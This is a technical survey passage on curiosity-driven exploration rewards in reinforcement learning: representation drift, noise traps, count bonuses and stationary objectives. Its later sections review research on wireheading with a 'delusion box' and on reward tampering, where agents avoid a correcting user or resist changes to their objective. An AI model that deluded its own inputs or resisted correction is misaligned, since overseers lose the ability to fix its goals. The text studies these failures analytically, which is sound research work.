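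A version of *Mountain Car* with a noisy extra action shows a drawback. The table gives the percentage of the car's position and velocity combinations that each method reached, averaged over five runs.

| Reward | No noise | Noisy action |
|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 76.5 | 67.0 |
| Disagreement | 91.2 | 61.0 |
| Variance subtraction | 33.0 | 13.2 |
| Random network distillation | 45.5 | 28.0 |
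| Error over inverse dynamics features | 90.9 | 12.8 |

Noise hurt learning progress the least, but without noise it did much worse than disagreement. With noise, it did better than disagreement, but by less than the standard deviation of its own results, which was 14.6 points. Variance subtraction did badly here even without noise, unlike in the grid-world experiments of the paper that proposed it.

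### Progress over everything seen so far

Bhaskara and Wang start by aiming to reward each update for how much it lowers the model's error on every transition the agent has visited, not just the latest. Computing this directly would mean testing the model on all of these transitions at every step. But if later rewards count as much as earlier ones, the sum over a training run simplifies. A transition's error after one update is also its error before the next, so the intermediate values cancel, leaving each transition's error at the time of the visit minus its error at the end of training.

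The agent has no access to the final error, so a critic network estimates it from the errors just after each update. The reward is the current error minus this estimate. Plain prediction error is the special case where the estimate is always zero.

They tested it in a 30-by-30 grid. Each cell in one half showed a fixed pattern of 200 black or white pixels, and each cell in the other half showed a new random pattern at every visit. After 35,000 steps, the model's average error on the learnable half was 1.86 with the critic, 7.11 with plain prediction error as the reward, and 2.94 when the reward was the improvement from a single update. Random wandering gave 2.35, a lower error than either of the last two rewards.

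In the same experiment, random network distillation ended with an error of 6.84 when it received the patterns and 2.22 when it received the agent's position. Changing only the input removed most of its problem with noise. However, the designers knew that position was the right thing to count. The critic did better, and its reward did not depend on a separate choice of input for novelty.

In *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) asked whether an agent could measure progress without updating a model. They used a sequence model pretrained on many environments, which adapts to a new one from the record of events so far. One possible reward for an observation is how much better all the model's later forecasts are with that observation in the record than with it masked.

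This reward can count learning what state the world is in as learning how the world works. Seeing a new picture from the remote improves the forecast of the next image, so the robot earns the same 3.3 bits as with hidden-state curiosity, even if its model already describes exactly how the remote works. The robot could earn this reward again by pressing the remote and waiting. Elmoznino and colleagues prove that no reward built from a finite number of such forecasts equals the information gain in every environment of a general class. The extra term for learning the state disappears if outcomes depend on the agent's action but not on the current state, as in many designed experiments. The reward then approaches the information gain as the record gets longer.

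### Facts that the embedding hides

None of these measures can reward an agent for something the embedding leaves out. If the embedding keeps only the robot's position, the door adds nothing to the prediction error, the models cannot disagree about it, and there is no progress in predicting it to measure. The same limit applies to Pathak and colleagues' disagreement experiments, which all used an embedding: random features for games and navigation, a classifier's features for digits, and features from a network trained on photographs for the robot arm.

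An embedding can also keep an event but drop its cause. If it keeps the door but drops the lamp that determines whether the lever works, the door appears to open at random. The predicted variance rises to 0.25, the models all forecast 0.5, z records what the door did, and the error stops falling. The door then counts as noise under all four measures, and the robot leaves. Plain prediction error would have kept the robot at the lever indefinitely. So the measures that stop the robot from watching the noisy TV can also make it abandon a rule it could have learned from the full image.

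Noise in the same image can hide progress too. If the features include 100 pixels of static as well as the door, learning what the lever does lowers the expected squared error only from 100.25 to 100. Learning Progress Monitoring then gives a total reward of about 0.0025, while random variation in the static changes the log error by about 0.14 between frames. Without the static, a single update could earn 1.39.

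### Learnable but irrelevant surprises

Suppose the lobby screen shows a film of 1,000 frames that repeats in a fixed order, and each frame is a different pattern of 100 black and white pixels. An untrained model that forecasts 0.5 for each pixel makes a squared error of 25 per frame. If each viewing halves the gap between the forecast and the actual pixel values, the robot earns a total reward of about 33,000 by the time it memorizes the film, compared with one third for the lever. The film contains no noise, so even an ideal subtraction of noise leaves this reward unchanged. Disagreement and hindsight also reward the robot for parts of the film it has yet to learn.

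These totals follow from the definitions. Real networks would learn some frames from others, but the problem does not depend on the exact numbers. A measure of reducible error detects whether something can be learned, not whether it is worth learning. An embedding can exclude the film from the start. Inverse dynamics training, for example, does little to make the encoder keep the film, because the film plays the same way whatever the robot does.

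### Randomness that the embedding has to keep

Some random things matter, such as the trolley that may block the corridor. The embedding should keep the trolley, but then its unpredictable turns produce reward. With a measure that removes noise from the reward, the features can still show where the trolley is, and the robot can learn that it blocks the way without earning a lasting reward for watching it turn.

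Unlearnable surprise occurs naturally in the Atari game *Bank Heist*. The player drives a getaway car through mazes, and banks reappear in random places each time the car enters or leaves one. Because the agent's own action triggers the change, inverse dynamics features do not protect the agent from this surprise. Mavor-Parker and colleagues found that an agent with these features kept driving in and out of mazes and dropping dynamite, whose explosions it also could not predict. When they applied variance subtraction within the same features, the car covered more of the maze but scored fewer points. The agent that kept driving in and out had been scoring because banks sometimes reappeared on top of its car.

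Jarrett and colleagues compared their agents' scores in this game and found the opposite pattern, with the hindsight version scoring far more than the trapped BYOL-Explore. So the score alone cannot show whether an agent has escaped this trap. The area the car covered is more direct evidence, and it favours combining the two approaches.

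## How the reward moves while the embedding is being learned

An office robot can pull the same lever on Monday and Friday, see the same door open, and earn different intrinsic rewards. The forward model may have learned what the lever does. The robot's memory may have filled with similar observations, which lowers a novelty reward. Or training may have changed the encoder, so the same images now produce different features. Designers intend the first two changes because they lower the reward for familiar things. The third is representation drift, which changes the reward even though the building and what the robot has learned about it are the same.

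Lintunen (2025) points out in *VendiRL* that a reward computed from a network's parameters is likely to change when those parameters change. The causes of a change in reward are hard to tell apart in a running agent. For example, the Intrinsic Curiosity Module of Pathak and colleagues trains its encoder and its forward model on the same steps, so a falling reward could come from a change in either one.

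### A test for drift

An experimenter could isolate drift by holding the data fixed and changing only the encoder:

1. Save a copy of the encoder at regular intervals during training.
2. Set aside some recorded transitions as probes, and a separate set of recorded transitions as training data.
3. For each saved encoder, train a new forward model on that training data and compute the reward for every probe.
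4. Repeat the third step with different initial weights, to see how much the rewards vary when the encoder stays the same.

Every forward model was trained on the same experience, so any difference beyond the variation found in the fourth step comes from the encoder. For a novelty reward, the experimenter would pass all the stored images through each saved encoder and recompute the counts or distances.

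Refitting the forward model matters because an encoder update also makes the old model's forecasts out of date. Suppose the robot's forward model correctly predicts that the lever always opens the door, and forecasts 1 for the door feature. If the encoder then doubles that feature, the outcome is 2, and the robot receives a reward of 1 for an event it could already predict. This error lasts only until the forward model has adjusted to the new scale. The test removes it by refitting the model, which leaves the lasting change in reward. A running agent's reward includes both, so an experimenter measuring the whole effect would also score the probes with the old forward model.

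### The door and the lamp

Suppose an embedding has one feature for the door and one for a lamp around the corner, and the forward model is still learning. When the robot pulls the lever, the model's forecast for the door is off by 0.5. When the robot turns the corner, the forecast for the lamp is off by 0.2. The squared errors are 0.25 and 0.04, so the robot prefers the lever.

Further training multiplies the door feature by 0.5 and the lamp feature by 3. A forward model refitted to the same data makes the same forecasts in the new units, so its errors become 0.25 for the door and 0.6 for the lamp. The rewards are the squares of these errors.

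| | Pulling the lever | Looking at the lamp |
|---|---|---|
| Original encoder | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| Rescaled encoder | 0.0625 | 0.36 |
| Rescaled encoder, rewards divided by 0.2 | 0.3125 | 1.8 |

The robot now prefers the lamp, although it has learned nothing new about either object and the embedding has lost no information.

The last row divides both rewards by a running standard deviation, set to 0.2 in the table, which Burda and colleagues use to keep the rewards on a steady scale. This helps when the whole embedding grows or shrinks, but both rewards are divided by the same number, so the lamp still earns 5.76 times as much as the lever.

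Normalising each feature separately, as batch normalisation does, would cancel this particular change. But it makes the reward depend on which images are in the batch, even when the encoder's weights stay the same. If the door is open in half of the images, its feature has a variance of 0.25, and a forecast that is off by 0.5 gives a reward of 1. If the robot has been elsewhere and the door is open in only 1% of the images, the same error gives a reward of about 25.

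*Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a related problem that arises when novelty scores are normalised within each batch. Suppose the three episodes in one batch cover 100, 110 and 120 squares of the floor plan, and the three in a later batch cover 10, 11 and 12. Subtracting each batch's mean and dividing by its standard deviation gives both batches the same scores, so the normalised reward doesn't show that the agent now explores only a tenth as much.

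### The loop from policy to encoder and back

The policy determines which images the robot collects. Those images train the encoder, which determines the reward that trains the policy, so a small change at any point in this loop can grow.

The earlier single-feature autoencoder encodes static instead of the door if the door is open in fewer than about 7% of its training images. A robot that keeps retraining this autoencoder on recent experience works the lever until the reward fades, as intended, and then wanders off. Once the share of recent images showing the open door falls below that threshold, retraining replaces the door with some combination of static pixels. The static gives a reward that never fades, so the robot stays at the screen, and the open door appears even less often in its new images. If someone then rewires the lever, the robot has no incentive to discover the change.

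The loop can also help the encoder represent new places. When a robot reaches a new room, it collects images of it, and an encoder trained on those images can represent what is there when a fixed encoder might not. *Pretraining in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes methods that deliberately build in this loop as a minimax game between a representation-learning algorithm, which trains the encoder to reduce a loss, and a policy, which is trained to find experience on which that loss is still high.

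### Collapse and inflation

An encoder can lower the forward model's error by changing the features instead of improving the forecasts. In the extreme case, called feature collapse, the encoder gives every image the same vector and the reward is zero everywhere.

Partial collapse is harder to notice than total collapse. Halving every feature cuts the forward model's squared error to a quarter. The inverse loss in the Intrinsic Curiosity Module prevents total collapse, but it does not constrain the scale of the features, because the inverse model can compensate for halved features by doubling its first-layer weights. If the forward loss also trains the encoder, shrinking the features lowers the joint loss, and the reward can fall while the robot learns nothing. Normalising the features prevents this uniform shrinking.

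The opposite problem arises if training the policy can change the embedding that supplies its reward. *RIDE* (2020) rewards an agent for the distance between successive embeddings, and warns that in this case the agent could increase its reward by spreading the embeddings apart, whatever the observations contained. The method avoids this by giving the policy a separate network and using the learned embedding only to compute the reward.

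A common remedy for both problems is to block training signals, as Keller and colleagues did between the intrinsic rewards and the world model. Two of their three world models do not reconstruct images, so they need another protection against collapse. These two models use redundancy reduction, which trains matching features to agree while keeping different features from duplicating one another. A constant feature cannot satisfy this objective because it has no variation to match.

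These measures stop the agent from changing its reward directly. The agent can still change it indirectly through the data it collects to train the encoder, and an encoder trained on a separate loss can still change the scale of the door and the lamp in the embedding.

### Freezing or slowing the encoder

A frozen encoder does not drift. *Explore Beyond the Boundary Using Entropic Information* (2026) uses a fixed random encoder to estimate novelty, partly because it needs no updates during training. The inputs must also stay on a fixed scale. Burda and colleagues ran a random agent for 10,000 steps and normalised all later images with the mean and standard deviation of its observations.

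However, a frozen encoder cannot adapt to what the agent finds. Even if a designer trains the office robot's encoder on early experience before freezing it, the encoder might represent the lobby in detail but have no useful features for the rooms behind the door.

Slowly changing targets, such as those in *BYOL-Explore*, give the forward model time to adjust, which reduces the temporary error after each update, but they do not remove the lasting change in reward. If the lamp feature eventually triples, the same gap in the robot's knowledge of the lamp produces nine times the reward, whether the tripling took a hundred steps or a million.

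Burda and colleagues also found that running more copies of the environment in parallel made training much more stable, and they typically used 128. More copies enlarge each training batch, which probably makes the encoder less sensitive to the state of any one copy.

### Counts on a code that changes

Drift in the embedding changes count-based rewards abruptly. *#Exploration* (Tang, Houthooft and colleagues, 2016) trained an autoencoder with a layer of values between 0 and 1, rounded those values to bits, and shortened the string of bits by random projection. The agent received a bonus of β/√n, where n is the number of times the short code had occurred and β is a constant.

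Suppose the robot has seen the lobby 100 times, so its bonus there is 0.1β. If an encoder update flips one bit of the lobby's code, the count starts again and the next visit earns β. Another place may now receive the lobby's old code and its count, so that the robot's first visit there earns only about 0.1β.

Tang and colleagues therefore wanted the code for each state to stay fairly constant while the autoencoder kept learning. They suggest updating the autoencoder more slowly and using a much shorter code. Suppose each bit of the final code has an independent 1% chance of flipping in an update. A 256-bit code would then stay the same about 8% of the time, and a 16-bit code about 85% of the time. But 16 bits can distinguish at most 65,536 places, and the robot earns no separate novelty reward for two places with the same code.

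The training loss also includes a term that pushes each value towards 0 or 1. Without it, a unit that the autoencoder does not use can stay near 0.5, where a change from 0.49 to 0.51 would flip its bit.

In all six Atari games tested, agents scored higher with the learned code than with a fixed code computed from raw pixels. The margin was small in *Gravitar* (482 against 468) and large in *Solaris* (4,467 against 2,897). Agents using another fixed code, based on hand-designed image features, outscored those using the learned code in three of the six games. Learning the code therefore helped compared with using pixels, despite any drift, but the scores don't show how much the code drifted or how much that hurt performance.

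### Clearing the memory or letting it fade

Methods that store embeddings face the same problem, because older entries were computed by an earlier version of the encoder. Clearing the memory after each episode largely avoids it, since an episode is too short for the representation to change much. In *Unlocking the Power of Representations in Long-term Novelty-based Exploration*, Saade, Kapturowski and colleagues (2023) give this as the reason drift has little effect on the episodic memory in Never Give Up.

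The drawback is that the robot can collect the lobby's novelty reward again every morning. Saade and colleagues found that an agent with only an episodic memory could not solve *Montezuma's Revenge*, which they attribute to the game's need for long-term memory.

RECODE keeps one memory throughout training. It stores a fixed number of cluster centres, each with a count. A new embedding usually moves the nearest centre slightly towards itself and adds one to that centre's count. If no centre is close, the embedding may replace an existing centre, which RECODE picks with probability proportional to 1/c², where c is that centre's count.

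When the encoder changes, a centre can remain in memory after it has stopped matching any observations. Suppose the lobby's centre has a count of 1,000 and the encoder then moves the lobby's images to another part of the feature space. The old centre no longer matches anything, but its count makes it a million times less likely to be removed than a centre with a count of 1. RECODE therefore multiplies every count by a factor γ slightly below 1 at each step. With an illustrative γ of 0.9999, the old centre's count falls to 10 after about 46,000 steps, which makes it only 100 times less likely to be removed.

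This decay lowers the counts of centres that no longer match the encoder's output, but it does the same to places the robot has not visited for a while, so some familiar rooms become novel again. RECODE also measures distances relative to a running average, which compensates for changes in overall scale, but Saade and colleagues say that this alone is not enough over long periods.

Agents using RECODE were the first to reach the end screen of *Pitfall!*. In one such agent's memory, most clusters were older than a single episode, and the oldest dated back thousands of episodes. A long memory can therefore work with an encoder that is still learning.

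When several copies of an agent train in parallel, they can share one memory or each keep their own. RECODE shares one memory among all copies, so each centre is updated more often and the encoder changes less between updates. Lintunen, who rewards agents for learning a diverse set of skills, gives each copy its own memory. The same behaviour can then earn different rewards in different copies at the same moment, only because their memories differ. Lintunen limits this by refilling all the memories between rounds of training with fresh experience from the current skills.

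### When E3B cancels a change in the features

The elliptical bonus in E3B cancels some encoder changes exactly. Let S be the sum of phi(x_i) phi(x_i)^T over the earlier observations in the episode. The bonus is then

b = phi^T (S + λI)^−1 phi

Suppose the encoder changes so that every embedding phi becomes A phi, where A is an invertible matrix. S becomes A S A^T, and the new bonus is

b_A = phi^T A^T (A S A^T + λI)^−1 A phi

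Taking A and A^T out of the inverse gives

b_A = phi^T (S + λ(A^T A)^−1)^−1 phi

If λ is zero and S has an inverse, both bonuses equal phi^T S^−1 phi, whatever A is. If λ is positive, they generally differ unless A^T A is the identity, meaning that A only rotates or reflects the features.

A designer can't set λ to zero. Henaff and colleagues include the λI term because C = S + λI must be invertible from the first step. Their embeddings typically have between 256 and 1,024 features, so S alone isn't invertible until the agent has collected at least that many suitably different observations in the episode.

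Suppose λ is 0.1 and the door and the lamp each have their own feature, equal to 1 when the robot sees the object. A first sight of either earns 1/0.1 = 10. If the encoder multiplies the door's feature by 0.5 and the lamp's by 3, the effective λ becomes 0.4 for the door and about 0.011 for the lamp, so a first sight now earns 2.5 for the door and 90 for the lamp. After 100 earlier sightings, the bonus is about 0.01 for both objects, with or without this rescaling. With a positive λ, the rescaling therefore nearly cancels for familiar objects but still changes the bonus for new ones, which earn the largest bonuses.

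It also requires that the same matrix apply to every embedding in the sum. E3B meets this condition because it updates its encoder after an episode and then starts an empty memory. If the memory instead spanned the update, the lobby could have been stored 100 times as (1, 0) and then be represented by the new encoder as (0, 1), so another visit would earn the full 10. The cancellation also fails if the encoder changes the features nonlinearly or stops representing the door.

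### Showing the policy what determines its reward

Even an intended change in reward makes learning harder. The agent's value function estimates future reward from past rewards, and Morere and Ramos (2020) point out in *Intrinsic Exploration as Multi-Objective RL* that old bonuses persist in this estimate. An agent may keep returning to a place after the bonus there has gone, or move back and forth between neighbouring places. If each visit moves the estimate a tenth of the way towards the current reward, an estimate of 1 takes 22 visits to fall below 0.1 after the reward drops to 0.

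Morere and Ramos learn separate value functions for the task and for exploration, and add them only when choosing an action. This keeps the changing exploration bonus from distorting the task values and lets a designer switch exploration off at any time. The exploration values still have to adapt as the bonus changes.

*Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives* (Creus Castanyer, Romoff and Berseth, 2023) proposes another approach, SOFE, which adds the statistics that determine the bonus to the policy's input. For a count-based reward these are the visit counts, and for E3B they are the matrix C or its diagonal. An image of the lobby alone does not distinguish the first visit, which earns a large bonus, from the hundredth. With the statistics included, the reward still falls with repeated visits, but it is a fixed function of the policy's input.

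One maze required 75 coordinated moves to reach the goal, and no agent reached it without an exploration bonus. Three learning algorithms came close to the best possible result, but only when the policy could see the counts. One of them had a recurrent memory and could in principle have kept count itself, but it still benefited from seeing them. In a harder set of image-based mazes, agents using E3B reached the goal consistently only with SOFE, though plain E3B had already solved the MiniHack task in the same study. These comparisons used six runs.

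Creus Castanyer and colleagues also compared SOFE with DeRL, which trains separate policies for exploring and for the task, in DeepSea, a grid task that gets harder as the grid grows. They report better results for SOFE in the harder versions. That holds for the DQN learning algorithm:

| Method | Size 10 | Size 14 | Size 20 | Size 24 | Size 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeRL with DQN | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.10 |
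| SOFE with DQN | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.42 |

With the A2C algorithm, SOFE scored lower than DeRL at four of the five sizes, and with PPO the results were mixed. The advantage may therefore depend on the learning algorithm.

SOFE addresses changes in the reward caused by accumulating memory, but not those caused by drift in the encoder. Creus Castanyer and colleagues acknowledge that changing network weights make many intrinsic rewards unstable, but their analysis of E3B treats the matrix C as the only part that changes, although the encoder is also learning. Extending the method to the encoder would mean giving the policy some description of the encoder's weights. SOFE also assumes that each update to the statistics depends only on the latest step, which is true of adding one to a count but not of training an encoder on batches of past experience. Even a policy given an exact description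 of how the encoder had changed would still go to the lamp, because the lamp would still give more reward.

### Few direct measurements

Very few studies seem to have measured representation drift directly. The studies above compare agents' scores, which reflect both drift and the quality of the features. Learned features beat frozen random ones in E3B and *BYOL-Explore*, which suggests that better features helped more than a stable reward did in those tests. Burda and colleagues credited the good Atari results of random features partly to the features' stability, but did not test that explanation separately.

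Henaff and colleagues found that E3B did worse on MiniHack when it never cleared its memory. Encoder drift would cause this, but MiniHack builds a new dungeon for every episode, so old memories would be misleading even with a frozen encoder.

A researcher could narrow down how much reward drift harms an agent by training one agent with an encoder that learns during training, then training a second from scratch with the final encoder frozen. If the second agent did no better, drift probably did the first little harm. If it did much better, drift would be only one possible reason, because the second agent would also have had good features from the start.

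## Whether an intrinsic objective can be kept fixed when the representation changes

The office robot's reward for an event is ||f(x, a) − phi(x')||², where the forecast f(x, a) and the embedding phi(x') are lists of numbers whose meaning depends on the encoder. If a designer replaces an encoder that has 288 outputs with one that has 512, the old forecast and the new embedding have different lengths, so the reward can't be computed. If the new encoder also has 288 outputs, the formula still gives a number, but it may compare unrelated features. For example, the seventh output may have tracked the door before the change and the lobby screen after it. An objective defined in terms of features is undefined once those features are gone, unless someone specifies how to translate it to the new ones.

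A designer could keep only the formula and accept that the same event may now earn a different reward. Keeping the rewards themselves fixed would be too strict, because a curiosity reward should fall as the robot learns. A workable requirement is that the reward depend only on the event and on what the robot knows about it:

r = R(event, knowledge)

An encoder update may change how the robot stores its knowledge. If it also changes R, the objective has changed.

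### Ontological crises

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes this problem for agents in general. An agent's ontology is the set of states and objects in its model of the world. Suppose a programmer defines an agent's goal as a certain room temperature, and defines temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent later adopts a quantum model that contains no clearly defined atoms, it can no longer evaluate its goal. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis and proposes to resolve it by translating each state of the new model into states of the old one.

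The procedure works on models with a finite number of hidden states. Each model has a table of transition probabilities for every action and a table giving the probability of each sensor reading in each state. Let τ(s_0 | s) be the probability that the new state s corresponds to the old state s_0. The value of a new state is then the average value of its old counterparts:

U_new(s) = Σ τ(s_0 | s) U_old(s_0)

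De Blanc wants τ to depend on how the two models behave and not on how anyone has labelled their states. If the models are identical in structure, τ should match them exactly. To find τ, the procedure also looks for a second map that leads back from old states to new ones, and scores the pair as follows:

1. Translate a new state into the old model, predict the effect of an action there, and translate the result back. Compare it with the new model's own prediction.
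2. Do the same in the other direction.
3. Compare the sensor readings that each model predicts for corresponding states.
4. Add up the KL divergences from all these comparisons, and adjust both maps to make the total as small as possible.

In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four positions, and its goal is to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five positions. The best of ten runs of the search matched each end of the old corridor with the same end of the new one, and split the new middle position about equally between the two old middle ones. The translated goal assigns 1 to the right-hand end and 0 to every other position, as one would hope.

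That goal is easy to translate because the agent can see when it is at an end. If the goal had been the third of the four old positions, the same map would give a value of 1 to the fourth new position and about 0.5 to the third. It is unclear whether those values are right, since the designer might have meant "third from the left" or "next to the right-hand end", which were the same position in the old model.

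De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and computationally impractical for large models. The method also assumes that the agent's sensors and actions stay the same, and it does not cover continuous states, so it does not apply to an image encoder with hundreds of continuous outputs.

### Translating a curiosity reward

De Blanc translates the values of states, but a curiosity reward also depends on what the agent knows. The following application to the office robot is only an illustration.

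Suppose the robot's old model has two door states, open and closed, and cannot represent the latch that the caretaker sets on half of all mornings. The lever works only when the door is unlatched, so the first pull of each morning earns an intrinsic reward of 0.25. The robot then acquires a model with three states: open; closed and latched; and closed but unlatched. The camera shows the same closed door in the last two, so de Blanc's criterion maps both to the old "closed" state.

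The translated reward is still the squared error in forecasting whether the door will open, but the forecast now comes from the better model. If the robot first looks at the green lamp, which is lit whenever the door is latched, it can predict what the lever will do and gets no reward for pulling it. If it does not look, its expected reward for pulling the lever is still 0.25. Looking at the lamp earns no reward either, because latched and unlatched translate to the same state in the old representation. A robot that plans to maximise this reward will therefore avoid looking at the lamp.

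The translation preserves the old objective, so the new one still doesn't depend on the latch. A designer who wanted the robot to investigate the latch would have to add it to the objective, because no map between the two models can determine whether it belongs there.

### The delusion box

An agent could avoid ontological crises if its objective referred only to raw observations, because the set of possible observations stays the same whatever model the agent adopts. De Blanc mentions this option but rejects it, since designers usually care about the world rather than the agent's inputs. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, show how an agent could exploit such an objective. They imagine a delusion box, a device between the environment and the agent's sensors that runs any program the agent gives it, so the agent can replace its observations with any others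 it chooses.

They considered four idealised agents that differ in what they try to maximise:

| Agent | What it maximises | Use of the delusion box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward it observes | Shows itself the maximum reward |
| Goal-seeking | Reaching a goal defined by its observations, soon | Shows itself the observations that count as success |
| Prediction-seeking | The number of correct predictions | Shows itself a predictable sequence |
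| Knowledge-seeking | The number of possible environments it can rule out | Does not use it consistently |

Let P be the probability that the first agent assigns to the box being real, and let r̄ be the average reward it expects without using the box, on a scale from 0 to 1. Using the box yields at least P per step, and not using it yields at most P r̄ + (1 − P). Using the box is therefore better when P exceeds 1/(2 − r̄), which is two thirds if r̄ is 0.5.

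The knowledge-seeking agent gains little from the box because its own program determines the output, so it cannot learn anything about the outside environment by watching that output. Ring and Orseau argue for most of these results rather than prove them, and this one concerns an optimal agent that already knows the true environment.

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) adds two conditions to the result. A knowledge-seeking agent may prefer real observations to those from a delusion box if the box cannot produce every observation at random with equal probability and the agent cannot predict the environment. The action that filled *BYOL-Explore*'s view with random pixels broke the first condition, because it was in effect a delusion box that could generate noise.

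### Knowledge-seeking agents

Orseau, in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, introduced an agent that needs no teacher and whose only goal is to explore its world as well as possible. It seeks observations that it considers improbable, because these rule out the most environments. According to *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015), this agent eventually behaves optimally in any deterministic environment that a computer could simulate, but noise distracts it in random environments.

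In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) therefore replaced improbability with information gain. They show that the new agent does not treat noise as information, and that it learns to predict even the consequences of actions it does not take.

*AIXIjs* (2017) demonstrates the difference in a grid world where a tile next to the starting position emits random observations. Two agents that seek improbable observations stayed to watch the tile and stopped exploring, while the agent that seeks information gain explored normally. The designers placed the tile to trap the first two agents, so the demonstration shows that the failure can happen but does not measure how often it would.

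### Utility computed from a model

An agent meant to do more than gather knowledge needs another defence against the delusion box. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) proposes that the agent first infer a model of its environment and then compute its utility from the states of that model. Hibbard gives the example of a dog owner who cannot see the dogs but is content because, based on a mental model, the owner believes they are resting in the kitchen. A film of happy dogs would not be a substitute, because the owner would know it was a film.

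In symbols, if q is the learned model, h is the history of actions and observations, and z is a possible history of hidden states, then

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) u_q(h, z)

In the second of Hibbard's two small examples, the agent can directly observe a true-or-false variable that gets a new random value every four steps. The agent earns 1 whenever it predicts the variable correctly, and it has a delusion box that can overwrite its observations. If it watches the real variable, it is right on three steps out of four and half the time on the fourth, for an average of 0.875. If it keeps the box on, it loses track of the variable and averages 0.5, so it leaves the box off.

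The protection against self-delusion comes from the agent's need for accurate estimates. But Hibbard points out that an agent with a perfect model of a deterministic environment no longer needs to observe it, so the agent has nothing to lose by deluding itself. The results also rest on two examples rather than a general proof.

This approach brings the original problem back, because the agent has to learn the model that defines the states. The model does not exist yet when the designer writes the objective, so the designer has to write a description that the agent will later match to something in the model. In Hibbard's first example, the description is "the environment variable that is not observed". The learned model might contain no such variable, or several. Hibbard says that the agent would then fail, or keep learning to try to find a match. If the agent keeps learning after it finds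 a match, the description may later match something else.

*Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* responds to the objection that an agent's model may be inaccurate by saying that such an agent has simpler and more serious problems. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer is in danger whatever their utility function. That is a fair reply for an agent that has finished learning about its surroundings, but a curious agent has an inaccurate model most of the time, and its reward is meant to improve that model. Hibbard's agents begin with a separate training objective and switch to the model-based one only when the model is good enough. Curiosity belongs to that first period, when the agent doesn't yet have the states that could define a fixed objective.

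### Which agents would protect their objective

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) shows that whether an agent tries to preserve its goals depends on how it uses its reward function. People sometimes argue that a capable agent will try to preserve its goals so that its future self keeps working towards them. If that is true of the curious robot, it might help to keep its own reward fixed.

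Their example is a grid world where the designer wants the agent to collect diamonds, but the reward function starts out mistakenly rewarding rocks. If the agent passes a square where the user stands, the user corrects the function. On other squares, the agent can change the function itself. The best policy differs between three kinds of agent:

| Agent | Behaviour in the grid world | Incentive |
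|---|---|---|
| Maximises whatever reward it will receive | Makes both rocks and diamonds pay, then collects both | Change the reward function |
| Plans with its current reward function and anticipates changes to it | Avoids the user and collects rocks | Preserve the reward function |
| Plans with its current reward function as if it would never change | Does not avoid the user, and collects diamonds after the correction | None |

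An agent trained on a reward that another program computes has no incentive to keep that program the same, as long as the reward is high. Only an agent that judges possible futures by its current objective has an incentive to preserve that objective. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, had already proved a similar result for agents that can rewrite themselves. Such an agent avoids harmful changes to its goals if it foresees how they would affect its later actions and judges the resulting future by its current goals.

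Most curious agents in the experiments above are of the first kind. The Intrinsic Curiosity Module computes a reward and trains a policy on it, but the policy does not plan for changes to the encoder. If an action leads to encoder training that raises later rewards, trial and error can reinforce that action. A planner such as Plan2Explore evaluates imagined futures with its current models. If those futures leave out the training of its networks, it resembles the third kind and also has no incentive to protect its encoder.

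Everitt and colleagues also assume that the reward depends only on the state of the environment and that the reward function does not affect that state. These assumptions are harder to satisfy with a learned encoder. A curiosity reward also depends on the agent's knowledge, so the "state" would have to include that knowledge, which an encoder update can change.

A robot of the second kind might not be an improvement. If its first encoder missed the lamp, the robot could resist an update that would make it curious about lamps. Everitt and colleagues warned in 2016 that an agent of this kind will resist attempts to correct a badly chosen objective. If its objective is supposed to change as it learns, it will have an incentive to turn itself into an agent that does not learn. It may also stop exploring, because deliberate exploration usually lowers the utility it expects.

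Everitt and colleagues' later paper discusses another design, in which the agent pursues the reward function that would have resulted if a fixed, harmless policy had been acting from the start. By analogy, a designer could train the robot's encoder only on images that a fixed policy collects. The robot then couldn't change its encoder by sitting in front of the screen. But if the fixed policy never goes through the door, the encoder won't learn about the rooms behind it.

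### Four candidate anchors

A designer who cannot rely on the agent to protect its objective has to tie the reward to something that encoder updates leave alone.

The robot can use a learned encoder to supply the forward model's input and a frozen reference encoder to supply only its targets. Suppose the lever opens the door only when a lamp is green, and the frozen encoder records the door. When the learned encoder begins to record the lamp, the forecasts improve and the reward for pulling the lever falls from 0.25 to 0. It should fall, because the robot now understands the lever. This arrangement meets the requirement that the reward depend only on events and knowledge. However, the robot will never be curious about anything the frozen encoder omits, and the reward loses its meaning if someone replaces the camera with a different kind of sensor.

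An invertible change of features leaves information gain unchanged, and a reward that scores what raw observations reveal about the world needs no embedding as its target. But the amount of information depends on which hypotheses the agent considers. In the lever example, the first pull gave one bit and later pulls gave none because the robot considered only two hypotheses, that the lever always opens the door or that it never does. If the robot also considers a third, equally likely hypothesis, that the door opens at random half the time, the first pull gives 0.67 bits and the second gives 0.32. These values differ because the model class has changed, even though the lever and the images are the same.

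Orseau and colleagues start with every environment that a computer could simulate, including random ones, so that no later discovery falls outside the set. But nobody can compute the agent's beliefs exactly. Hibbard notes that AIXI, a theoretical agent built on the same kind of prior, is not computable. A practical agent has to use a smaller set of hypotheses, and later enlarging that set changes its reward. Information gain also rewards the agent for learning useless facts, such as the order of the frames in a long film.

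**Distances defined by the environment.** The smallest number of steps from the lobby to the room behind the door does not depend on how the robot encodes either place. A novelty reward could use that distance instead of the distance between embeddings, much as behavioural metrics compare states by their consequences. De Blanc's method similarly matches states by how they behave and ignores their labels.

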